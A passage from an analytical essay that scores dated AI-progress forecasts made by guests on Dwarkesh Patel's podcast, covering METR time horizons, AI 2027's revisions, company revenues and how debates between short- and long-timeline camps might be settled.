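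One lost bet is weak evidence about forecasters in general, but others made similar mistakes. In Erdil and Barnett's discussion, Erdil said that the leading companies' revenue had grown faster than he predicted in 2023. Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that revenue projections for OpenAI and Anthropic had consistently been too low, though he suspected this was deliberate.

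The table gives annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The Anthropic figures are Amodei's, and the forum discussion *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* collects the OpenAI figures.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $100 million | – |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | – |
| End of 2025 | $9–10 billion | $20 billion, according to the company |
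| Early 2026 | A few billion dollars more | $25 billion, according to The Information (unconfirmed) |

OpenAI's revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to You and Bye, so it had at least doubled in about eight months. Amodei guessed in February that Anthropic's growth would slow somewhat during 2026, although there was no sign of that in January.

This growth is the best evidence that firms can adopt AI quickly. Amodei said that many large firms were taking shortcuts in their purchasing process because Claude Code was so productive. They were moving much faster than when Anthropic offered only direct access to its models, as we would expect if weaker products had been part of the obstacle. But the total is still small. OpenAI's $40 billion is less than a thousandth of the $50 trillion that Patel says people earn in wages.

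### Adoption, output and employment

Counting the firms that use AI can't separate the two explanations, since a firm may not use AI either because it is slow to adopt it or because AI would do little for it. Profits are a somewhat better test. If slow adoption were the whole problem, we'd expect more firms to profit as adoption rose. But if that didn't happen, the models wouldn't necessarily be to blame, because firms might have bought agents without reorganising their work around them.

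Programmers are a more informative case, because many of them have already adopted AI. Patel asked Amodei why there was no renaissance of new software. Erdil's view of jobs suggests one answer. Suppose coding is a third of the work of releasing a program (an invented figure). If AI doubled the speed of coding and changed nothing else, firms could release 20% more programs. Even if coding were instant, they could release only 50% more.

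Patel also reminded Amodei of the 2025 study in which, he said, experienced developers using AI felt more productive but got about 20% less done. Slow adoption by their employers cannot explain this, because the developers were already using the tools, but coding agents have improved a great deal since then.

Amodei estimated in February 2026 that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by 15% to 20% overall, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. Hardly any company could have adopted Claude more easily than Anthropic, which makes it, so slow adoption can't explain why the gain was so small. The remaining explanations are the models' limitations at the time and other constraints on research, such as the supply of chips.

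Employment figures are harder to interpret. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues have found that employment among young workers has fallen behind in the jobs most exposed to AI. If AI caused the gap, models can already replace some beginners. Patel's explanation predicts that beginners would be replaced first, because experienced workers know things about their firm that a model can't learn. But firms that are slow to adopt AI might also stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone, so the finding fits both explanations.

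Patel suggested to Karpathy that wages could be misleading too. They were discussing radiologists, whose jobs the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had wrongly predicted would disappear. Patel speculated that as AI takes over more of a job, the people who do the rest become more valuable, because someone who handles only the last 1% of each case can deal with a hundred times as many. Wages might therefore keep rising until AI did 99% of the work, then collapse when it did the rest.

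Karpathy didn't think this was happening in radiology and said he would watch call centres instead. He expected some to bring in AI and then rehire some of their staff within a year or two. Patel said there was already evidence of such rehiring at companies adopting AI. A firm that rehires people after trying AI has not been slow to adopt it, so figures on rehiring would distinguish between the two explanations better than counts of firms that use AI, but Patel gave no such figures.

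## How the dated forecasts have turned out, and which guests revised them

Several guests made forecasts whose dates have now passed. To score these fairly, we should count a statement only if the speaker named both an event and a date, and go by what the speaker said at the time. Headings and later summaries tend to sound more certain than the speaker did. Within weeks, Patel had restated Douglas's conditional answer about taxes as an unconditional forecast. The title of Aschenbrenner's episode dates AGI to 2027, but in the conversation he gave 2027 or 2028 for models "as smart as the smartest experts".

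Each forecast gets one of four verdicts: met, missed, not yet due or too vague. A forecast is too vague if two fair-minded people could see all the evidence and still disagree about whether the event had happened. Eli Lifland said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that he and his co-authors wanted specific hypotheses because working through the details is valuable even when a particular hypothesis is unlikely.

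| Speaker | Forecast | Due | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023 | Over an hour's talk, a model is "basically like a generally well educated human" | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Met | Users' impressions |
| Legg, October 2023 | "50% chance that we have AGI by 2028" | End of 2028 | Not yet due | – |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Models "basically smarter than most college graduates" | 2025–2026 | Too vague | Depends on what counts as smart |
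| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Largest training cluster: "By 2026, that's a gigawatt" | End of 2026 | Not yet due | Largest AI data centre at about 946 megawatts in September 2026 |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Models "as smart as the smartest experts" | 2027–2028 | Not yet due | – |
| Kokotajlo, April 2025 | Agents "won't be making basic mouse click errors" | End of 2025 | Met | Inferred from OSWorld scores |
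| Kokotajlo, April 2025 | For organising an office happy hour, an agent that "can kind of do that, but unreliably" | End of 2025 | Met | Bricken's account of a similar task |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster | Early 2026 | Missed | Amodei's estimate for Anthropic |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | "a five times multiplier for algorithmic progress" | March 2027 | Not yet due | Authors now expect it later |
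| Erdil, April 2025 | Agents able to book a flight | End of 2025 | Met | OSWorld scores and Bricken's account |
| Douglas, May 2025 | Software agents that do "close to a day's worth of work for a junior engineer" | May 2026 | Met | METR's time horizons |
| Douglas, May 2025 | Patel's taxes, "if someone cares about it" | End of 2026 | Too vague | The condition excuses a miss |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds that AI can do a small business's taxes | 2028 | Not yet due | – |
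| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds that AI learns on the job as easily as a human | 2032 | Not yet due | – |

Five of the fourteen dated forecasts came true and one did not. Two are too vague to score, and the other six are still open, including both forecasts of AGI or something close to it.

### Three early forecasts

Amodei spoke to Patel the week after he testified to the US Senate in the summer of 2023, so his "two or three years" ran out in the summer of 2026. His forecast was about how a model would seem to someone who talked with it for an hour, so people's impressions are the right evidence. In April 2025, Patel told Erdil, "You forget you're often talking to an AI." Amodei deserves only a little credit, because he said this "could happen" and named no test. The forecast also implied less than it seemed to. When Patel asked why such a model wouldn't replace people, Amodei said AI research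 needs something good enough to speed up its thousand best experts, and a model that beats the average person at every task might still not do that.

Legg has since repeated his even odds for 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" means an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which includes exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Minimal AGI closely matches what he called AGI when he spoke to Patel in 2023, so his date for it has not changed.

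Legg also told Patel that models lacked episodic memory, the fast learning of particular things that lets you remember tomorrow what somebody told you today. He expected this to need a change in the models' design but saw no big obstacles. Three years later, agents still mostly rely on written notes between sessions, so this gap remains with a little over two years left in his forecast.

Aschenbrenner's claim about college graduates is hard to judge because "smarter" could refer to different abilities. By 2026, models could beat most graduates in a written exam, but they lacked a new employee's ability to remember from one day to the next what they had learned on the job. His forecast of a gigawatt cluster is easier to check. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation in September, at about 946 megawatts. That is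 about 5% short with three months left, although he was talking about a cluster for training, and a company may use part of a data centre to run models for customers.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner released with his interview. It rates three of his major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The prediction it rates as clearly wrong is that open-source models would fade.

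### Software tasks and the limits of METR's test

Douglas's forecast about software agents has the best evidence behind it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the 50% horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would leave Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes, still more than the "couple of hours of quite competent, independent work" that Douglas had offered as an alternative to a junior engineer's day of work.

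Models reached a horizon of a full day soon afterwards. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. A junior engineer would probably need longer than that to do the same work, though the model succeeds only half the time.

Horizons also grew faster than the trend Patel had quoted to Erdil and Besiroglu, in which they doubled every seven months. At that rate, the one-hour horizon of February 2025 would have reached about 3.3 hours a year later. The reported figure was nearly four times that, which implies a doubling every three to four months. METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

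METR's tasks are now too short to measure the strongest models reliably. To find a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez in 2025 that the original tasks ran from about a second to eight hours. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, its horizon is longer than the longest ones, and METR can only extrapolate it. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

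A working month of 167 hours is about 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. That would take 14 months if task length doubles every four months, or two years if it doubles every seven. At either rate, models would reach month-long tasks well before 2030, the year to which Patel had extrapolated the curve. But METR can't confirm this without longer tasks, and Erdil's objection that its tasks are unusually compact and easy to score applies to the whole curve.

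### Parts of a task and whole tasks on a computer

There is less evidence on computer use. Amodei said OSWorld scores had reached 65% to 70% by February 2026. If a typical task took ten actions (an invented figure) and one wrong action ruined it, an agent that completed 65% of tasks would have to get about 96% of its actions right. An agent that often notices and repairs its mistakes could click less accurately, but one that regularly missed the right button probably wouldn't score so well. So Kokotajlo was probably right about mouse clicks, though the scores come from just after his deadline and don't count clicking errors separately.

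Kokotajlo's forecast about planning an event required only that an agent sometimes succeed, and one may already have done so when he spoke. In May 2025 Bricken told Patel that the first time he used Anthropic's internal demonstration of computer use, which he called "the most beta thing possible", it planned a camping trip for him, checked the weather and navigated a US government booking site. This is an employee's account of his own company's product.

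The same account supports Erdil, who expected agents to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, though he gave no success rate. The OSWorld score of 65% to 70% suggests that he was right if he meant that an agent could usually do it, but wrong if he meant that a traveller could trust it with a credit card unsupervised.

Douglas said "Totally" when Patel asked whether an agent would be able to apply three effects in a row in Photoshop by May 2026. The table omits this forecast because an average over many computer tasks can't show whether agents can do this one.

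The gap between partial and full completion is much wider on a long job. Suppose that doing a small firm's taxes consists of 20 tasks, each as hard as an OSWorld task, and that the agent has a two-thirds chance of getting each one right. On average it would finish about 13 of the 20, which would make an impressive demonstration, but its chance of finishing all 20 would be about 0.03%. To have an even chance of finishing them all, it would need a 97% chance of getting each one right.

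Douglas made much the same distinction. He thought that in May 2026 an agent would be able to click through TurboTax, a popular tax program, but he didn't trust it to get Patel's taxes right. Patel's forecast for 2028 will come true only if AI does the whole job, so a score for partial work can't show whether it did.

### Do models still discover nothing?

In 2023, when Patel first asked why models had discovered nothing, Amodei agreed that they had made no big discoveries. He thought the models were not quite skilled enough to put together what they knew, but were "just on the cusp" of doing so. He thought biology was the most likely field for a discovery because discoveries there depend on knowing many facts, whereas a physicist may need to come up with a formula. He gave no date, so we can't score his answer.

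In May 2025 Bricken offered a counterexample from biology. He said a friend's organisation, Future House, had used a model to read a large amount of medical literature, make new connections and propose laboratory experiments. People ran the experiments and, after several rounds, found a promising new use for a compound. This is almost exactly what Patel had asked for, but Bricken had heard about it in conversation, and the group had not yet announced the result.

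The clearest change since then has come in mathematics. Tier 4 is the top level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology site, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best model had solved about 5% of Tier 4 when the tier launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. The problems have known answers, so solving them shows skill but doesn't count as discovery.

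The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 come closer to answering whether models can make discoveries. A model that the company had not released wrote them, and many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. If the checked proofs hold up and the results are new, it is no longer true that models discover nothing.

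But a computer can check a proof in seconds, while Patel's example of a discovery, using magnesium for migraine, had to be tested on patients. The results therefore fit Douglas's view that AI would advance first where answers are easy to check, and Kokotajlo's view that models discover little until someone trains them to.

The theorems that models proved in 2026 fit Erdil's view equally well. He expected AGI in 2045, but he also expected AI to automate abstract reasoning early, and mathematics is the purest case of such reasoning.

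### *AI 2027* at about two-thirds speed

*AI 2027* contains more checkable numbers than any of the interviews. In February 2026 its authors Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario.

They wrote that if this pace continued, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario's January 2027 is 21 months after publication, and at 65% speed that much progress takes about 32 months, which leads to December 2027. The scenario's December 2027 is 32 months after publication, and that much progress takes about 49 months, which leads to May 2029.

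The 65% depends on how the predictions are combined. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives between 58% and 66% when averaging by category. Treating every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the paper calls these a worse indicator. At 84%, the scenario's superintelligence would arrive around June 2028, and at 58% around November 2029. Its authors also expect computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, which would push the dates later unless help from AI made up for it.

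The scenario depends most on its prediction of how much AI speeds up AI research, which was too high. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026, while Amodei estimated that February that AI was speeding up Anthropic's work as a whole by only 15% to 20%. The two figures measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

A reader of the grading post objected that good data on AI speedups hardly exists, noting that individual users in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 had claimed speedups from 30% to 700%. The AI Futures Project replied that it wished it had better estimates too. It said its figure for early 2025 had been too high because METR had not yet published its study of developers who worked more slowly with AI. It now thought that figure was about right for late 2025.

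This miss is more informative than the 65% figure. Most of the 2025 predictions extended existing trends, and being somewhat late on a trend delays the later dates by a year or two. The speedup turns a trend into an explosion. If it grows more slowly than assumed, the steep part of the scenario could take longer as well as start later.

### Which guests moved their dates

Kokotajlo has revised his forecast more often, and more openly, than any other guest. He told Patel's readers in June 2025 that his median for the intelligence explosion was 2028, a year later than it had been when he was writing the scenario. When he spoke to Rodriguez later that year, his median for AGI was 2029. He has since moved it earlier. The events in the table differ slightly, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

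| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| While writing *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| June 2025 | Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Later in 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2029 |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
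| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |

The automated coder is a new milestone, which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Lifland's dates come from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). His median for the superhuman coder, a similar milestone, was 2030 when the scenario came out, so two revisions brought him almost back to his original forecast.

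Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez three reasons why the 2025 forecasts had later dates. First, his team's improved model produced later dates. Second, extrapolating from METR's first horizon study put month-long tasks a few years away and year-long tasks about two years after that. Third, METR's study of developers suggested that AI assistants gave them little or no speedup. He reasoned that if assistants that could manage one-hour tasks were already speeding up research by 25%, those that could manage month-long tasks would speed it up far more, so a smaller speedup now would mean slower progress later. He added that the study had been "hard mode" for AI, because the programmers knew their large codebases very well and mostly had little experience with AI tools.

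METR's measurements were also one reason for the move back towards earlier dates. The first change listed in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* is the switch to METR's Time Horizon 1.1, which shows faster recent doubling. The same series of measurements therefore moved Kokotajlo's date later in his 2025 revision and earlier in his 2026 one, and both revisions depend on a test that has nearly run out of tasks hard enough for the newest models. A later update from the AI Futures Project reports slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence, which it attributes to better modelling and more evidence.

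In August 2026 Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that he considered 2030 "a bit of a long timeline scenario" for superintelligence. That year was the median forecast of his colleague Thomas Larsen, who led the project's new scenario, *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo also said that people could reasonably argue about whether the best models already counted as AGI, because the term is deliberately vague. If so, his own 2029 forecast for AGI is hard to score. His forecasts for the automated coder and for superintelligence use clearer definitions.

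A median also doesn't show how wide these forecasts are. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that he put 80% or 90% probability on roughly the next ten years, and the remaining 10% to 20% on much later dates, in case AI stalled and investors gave up on it. Erdil expected a 20-year wait but gave about a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less.

In the exchanges covered here, Erdil and Besiroglu last gave dates in April 2025, and Douglas and Bricken in May 2025. Each pair said what would change their minds. ARC-AGI-3 only partly meets Besiroglu's test of an unfamiliar game, and OpenAI's revenue is far below the $500 billion he named. OSWorld scores of 65% to 70% seem to meet Douglas's test, which was weakly reliable computer-using agents by May 2026, so by that measure he had no reason to lengthen his timelines.

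In 2025 Patel moved his own forecast later because models struggle to learn on the job, and he still makes that argument. Chollet came to think more highly of the models but gave no date. Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents but did not withdraw his forecast that AGI is about a decade away.

### Why good records don't settle the dispute

Kokotajlo and Erdil made their forecasts for the end of 2025 in the same month, and both were about right. Erdil was arguably bolder, since he expected agents to book flights a year sooner than Patel had suggested. But Kokotajlo's and Erdil's dates for AGI were about 18 years apart.

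A correct forecast supports one view over another only if the other view made the event less likely. Suppose we start with even odds between Kokotajlo's view and Erdil's, and the chance of an agent that can book a flight by the end of 2025 is 80% on Kokotajlo's view and 70% on Erdil's. (All the figures here are invented.) When the agent arrives, our confidence in Kokotajlo's view should rise from 50% to only 53%. The two views differ more on other events, such as the arrival of the automated coder by the middle of 2028. If the chance of that is 50% on Kokotajlo's view and 10% on Erdil's, its arrival would raise our confidence in Kokotajlo's view from 50% to 83%, and its failure to arrive would lower it to 36%.

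Most of the forecasts that have come due, like the one about the flight, do little to settle the disagreement over timelines. Guests with short timelines saw the predicted abilities as steps towards AGI, while Erdil saw them as small parts of a job that would take much longer to automate. The outcome of Douglas's forecast for software agents gives slightly more support to short timelines, because METR's time horizons grew faster than Patel's seven-month doubling trend. But AI was speeding up research less than *AI 2027* predicted, and its forecast for 2027 and 2028 depends on that speedup.

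Forecasts can be easier to check in surveys than in interviews, because survey organisers fix the questions and measurements in advance. In May 2025, Patel told Douglas and Bricken that he wished they had recorded predictions the year before. By then AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, was running a survey on what AI would achieve in 2025. The survey was partly meant to track the worldview behind *AI 2027*, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project invited people to forecast that year's benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion, and how much AI would speed up its users.

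The scenario's own dates will be less useful as a test, because Kokotajlo has already moved his forecast. If no superhuman coder appears in March 2027, that will be little evidence against his present view. His median for the automated coder is mid-2028, the same year for which Legg gives even odds on AGI and Patel gives even odds on AI doing taxes.

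## What the interviews brought out that papers had not, and what they could not settle

Few of the forecasts whose dates have passed help decide between short and long timelines, so the interviews are more useful for their arguments than their predictions. Many of the arguments were already in print, though. Kokotajlo and Lifland published their takeoff model alongside *AI 2027*, and Erdil and Besiroglu had been writing about AI progress for years. To judge the format, we need to separate what Patel's questions drew out from what his guests had already written.

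### What was already in print

Kokotajlo told Patel that he was "not very confident" in the 5x multiplier for superhuman coders. He and Lifland had already written that it was just a guess and could be far too high or too low. They also noted that the forecast was closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's, and reported some dissent. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch had a median of about six and a half months for going from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, and a year for the next step. Kokotajlo and Lifland's medians were under four months for each. Adding the medians gives a rough total of 19 months for FutureSearch and seven for Kokotajlo and Lifland. This gap didn't come up in the interview's discussion of the intelligence explosion.

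Two weeks after releasing that interview, Patel released one in which he put the case for an explosion to Erdil and Besiroglu. The two camps had already argued about it in writing, when Kokotajlo and Lifland replied to an Epoch AI essay by Erdil and Barnett. Erdil and Barnett pointed out that research and development explains only about 20% of the growth in labour productivity, and that most of the rest comes from giving each worker more equipment, so they concluded that AI's value would come mainly from doing ordinary work. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this might eventually be true, but that automated research could still produce huge new capabilities quickly. Erdil and Barnett also thought AI research needed so many abilities that companies might automate it after most other jobs. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed about the abilities, but expected early automation because AI companies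 have the strongest incentive to automate their own research and the easiest access to data about it.

In the interview, Erdil asked how many orders of magnitude software could gain before a shortage of chips held it back. Nobody gave a number, although both sides had figures available. In GATE, Epoch AI's economic model, software can by default become at most 10,000 times as efficient as it is today. In Tom Davidson's model, which Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer, the limit is a trillion times. These limits correspond to about 13 and 40 doublings, a large difference when estimating how far an explosion could go.

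Patel also did not ask about an assumption in the model behind the 2027 date. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) allows for superexponential growth in time horizons, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before it (invented figures). Infinitely many doublings would then finish within 40 months, whereas steady four-month doublings would multiply the horizon by only about 1,000 in that time. In May 2025 Lifland added an analysis of how much this assumption mattered. Changes he made in response to feedback lengthened his timelines noticeably but not greatly.

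When Lifland appeared on AXRP in August 2026, the interview followed the steps of the model, including when time horizons become infinite. That approach is better for finding a weak assumption, while Patel's, which starts from objections and examples, is better for testing whether the authors can defend their conclusion to a skeptic.

### What the questions added

When Patel asked when a drop-in remote worker would arrive, Erdil and Besiroglu took less than half a minute to agree on which event they were forecasting and each give a date. Two forecasts of the same event are rare in this debate. Erdil's date added little to the written record, since he published the same median nine days later.

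Kokotajlo used the same technique on his host, most usefully when he defined a self-sufficient robot economy and pressed Patel to say when it would arrive. Patel said he would need to sit down and think about the numbers, but he gave a guess. The doubt had been whether superintelligence could transform science, and now the two disagreed about whether reaching a robot economy would take one year or ten. Kokotajlo also separated that step from later inventions such as nanobots, and said the scenario depended only on the robots. The exchange went beyond the takeoff model, which stops at superintelligence.

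When Patel asked for a historical precedent for the multipliers, Kokotajlo suggested the Industrial Revolution, but said that he was "just extemporizing" and hadn't thought about it before. He and Lifland had built the multipliers without a past case in which output rose sharply while only one input grew.

Erdil's best new objection to the poll about working with fewer chips was that the people polled would still benefit from discoveries others make with their own chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland had lowered the result for another reason but not for this one, so the poll probably understates how much an industry-wide shortage would slow research.

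The most useful narrowing of a disagreement began in an interview and finished in writing. In April 2025 Patel suggested that AIs might have to learn while deployed in the world. Kokotajlo said the scenario already included online learning, another name for continual learning, and within a minute they were discussing whether AIs would cheat on their benchmarks. This was their only serious disagreement, but they didn't put dates on it until June, in Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay and Kokotajlo's written reply.

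### A lunch that served as evidence twice

In both April interviews, Patel cited the hours saved by a researcher he had had lunch with the day before speaking to Kokotajlo and Alexander. He told them that the larger saving, on unfamiliar subjects, was 24 hours a week, but later told Erdil and Besiroglu that it was as many as 36.

Patel's description of the unfamiliar work had also changed. He told Kokotajlo it was something like wrangling a hardware library or modifying a kernel, the core of an operating system. He later described it to Erdil as making new connections and understanding how different parts relate, which sounds much more like research. He didn't mention Kokotajlo's explanation that models mostly save people the time they would spend looking things up.

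He also used the story to make a different point in each interview. In the *AI 2027* interview, it illustrated his surprise that models helped more with unfamiliar work than with routine work. In the later one, he used it as evidence that AI could speed up research without more chips, and asked Erdil to "draw that forward". But one person's estimate at one time is not enough to establish a trend.

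Nobody asked whether both savings happened in the same week, which matters more than the extra 12 hours. If the researcher works 60 hours a week (an invented figure) and saves 6 hours on familiar work and 24 on unfamiliar work every week, he does 90 hours' worth of work in 60, a speedup of 1.5x. If he instead saves 24 hours in one week out of five, when he works on an unfamiliar subject, and 6 hours in each of the others, the average speedup is 1.16x. Even a complete account would be weak evidence, because the developers in METR's 2025 study felt faster with AI but were slower.

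Speakers also misremembered other facts. In the second April interview, Erdil, Besiroglu and Patel tried to recall Amodei's 2023 forecast. Erdil thought it was AGI in two years and remarked that two years had passed. Patel agreed that it was two years, Erdil wondered whether it was three, and Besiroglu joked that they had one more year. Patel added that Amodei "has not been that well calibrated". In fact only 20 months had passed, and Amodei's two or three years had been for a model that seems well educated in conversation, not for AGI. The three speakers treated his forecast as nearly failed, but it came true.

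Patel also did not tell Erdil that Kokotajlo had admitted it would be difficult to train a model to make scientific discoveries. He said instead that the *AI 2027* team thought it "would not take that much extra compute". Both statements could be true, but Erdil did not hear the one that supports his own position.

Kokotajlo said nobody had seriously tried building software around a model to help it make discoveries. Patel thought Google DeepMind had, and Kokotajlo said "Maybe." Two weeks later Patel mentioned DeepMind's work to Erdil, but said he hadn't looked into how impressive the discovery was. Whether anyone had seriously tried could have been looked up, and a written exchange would probably have included the answer.

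### One host between two camps

Erdil never questioned Kokotajlo on the show. Each pair of April guests mostly agreed and heard their opponents' arguments from Patel, who sometimes changed them. If he relayed an argument badly, nobody present could correct him.

Opponents did debate each other directly elsewhere. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists three debates in which a member of the *AI 2027* team faced Sayash Kapoor or Arvind Narayanan, who both expect AI to spread gradually, as other technologies have. Kokotajlo debated Kapoor and Narayanan separately, and Lifland debated Kapoor.

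Besides investing in Erdil and Besiroglu's company, Patel had worked with them. Erdil had tutored him in history for a lecture series with Sarah Paine, his most popular guest, and suggested many of the good questions he asked her. Patel had also written a blog post with Erdil and Besiroglu about companies run by AI. These ties don't seem to have made him gentle, since he argued against both guests for most of the first hour. When he raised METR's time horizons, he said they had "been talking about" them privately and that he could already see Erdil getting ready to object. Private conversations like this probably improve the questions, but listeners can't know which objections the speakers had already dealt with off the air.

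Patel's notes made his guests' views sound firmer than they were. According to the notes, Erdil and Besiroglu "don't think an intelligence explosion is plausible", but in the conversation Besiroglu thought one quite likely if AGI arrived in 2027. Both men did doubt that an explosion would happen, partly because they doubted that AGI would arrive that soon.

When the speakers had no data, they swapped historical examples, which anyone can keep finding for either side. Patel said that Newcomen and Watt had developed the steam engine by tinkering, without a plan. Kokotajlo replied that small AI companies with a clear vision had repeatedly beaten bigger rivals that tried everything, and accused Patel of cherry-picking. Alexander cited China's growth after Deng Xiaoping and the success of SpaceX as cases of surprisingly fast progress. Patel said that both supported him, because China had copied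 Western technology and SpaceX had needed two decades of failed experiments.

One of Patel's analogies did identify what they needed to know, which was how much faster a smarter mind would learn. He imagined the emperor Constantine deciding that Rome should have an industrial revolution, and said that even with the idea of mechanisation, the next steps would be enormous. Kokotajlo liked the analogy and imagined modern people going back to Rome with the general picture but no practical skill. He said he didn't know whether they could shorten a 2,000-year wait to 200 years or to 20. Patel thought a person who knew how history had gone would do better than a superintelligence that didn't, while Kokotajlo thought the superintelligence would work out the main steps and learn more from each attempt. They agreed that progress depends on learning by doing, but neither had a way to measure how much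 greater intelligence would speed it up.

### Measuring whether anyone changes their mind

Patel went back and forth about an intelligence explosion before the *AI 2027* interview, but he didn't record how much his view changed or which arguments changed it. In April and May 2023, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a project designed to measure such changes and their causes. They called it an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

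*Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (Rosenberg, 2025), a peer-reviewed article, describes a Forecasting Research Institute project with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group put the risk at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. The two groups spent many hours reading and discussing the issue, and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts. Neither group moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would, on average, narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

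The discussions showed that the groups disagreed less about longer periods. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. So the disagreement was partly about timing, as it was for many of Patel's guests.

The Forecasting Research Institute's more useful contribution for interviewers is its way of scoring a question by its value of information, which depends on how much the answer would change a person's forecast. In its example, Eve gives a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. If her catastrophe forecast would be 3% whether or not the attack happened, the question about the attack has no value for her. In an example I made up, someone gives the same two numbers but would raise the 3% to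 10% after an attack. To be consistent, this person must drop to about 1.8% if no attack comes, so the question is informative for them.

Asked what would change his mind, Besiroglu gave a probability only for OpenAI reaching $100 billion of revenue, which would hardly affect his view. He named results that would affect it, but didn't say how likely he thought they were or what date he would move to, so we can't tell how far they would bring him towards Kokotajlo.

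Forecasters in METR's pilot survey with FRI had to give a numerical probability that AI progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Patel asked Besiroglu almost the same question, and Besiroglu answered "Quite high". That could mean 60% or 95%, so nobody can compare it with anyone else's estimate.

Structured questions can be unclear too. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary couldn't tell whether a criterion required an AI to break into secured private computing clusters. The reader thought this would be far harder than meeting the other criteria, since it would take a team of human engineers. But because the criteria were written down, the reader could identify the unclear one.

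Opponents can also narrow a dispute by publishing a joint statement. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* both appeared in April 2025. On the *AI 2027* side, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, possibly with superintelligence and nanofactories, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected gradual yearly improvement. That November, the two sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

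The two sides agreed on more than those descriptions suggest. According to an abstract of the statement by Kapoor and colleagues, both accept that AI will behave mostly like a normal tool until strong AGI exists, that current benchmarks will probably saturate by 2028, and that high scores don't mean AI can automate the corresponding work. The abstract also says that AI will keep failing at routine tasks until at least 2029. Kokotajlo is unlikely to have accepted this last point without conditions, since his median estimate that year for the arrival of AGI was 2029. The abstract probably left out the words "unless strong AGI arrives first", much as Patel's notes left out Besiroglu's qualifications.

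The statement doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and the two sides still have their main disagreement. The AI Futures Project called it a paradigmatic one, about whether AI will start improving itself within the next 2 to 10 years and become capable enough to make the other side's calculations irrelevant. But the statement removes several false disagreements. Under it, neither a saturated benchmark nor an agent's silly mistake in 2026 counts as a victory for either side. Patel's guests often argued over that sort of evidence.

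### What to settle before recording

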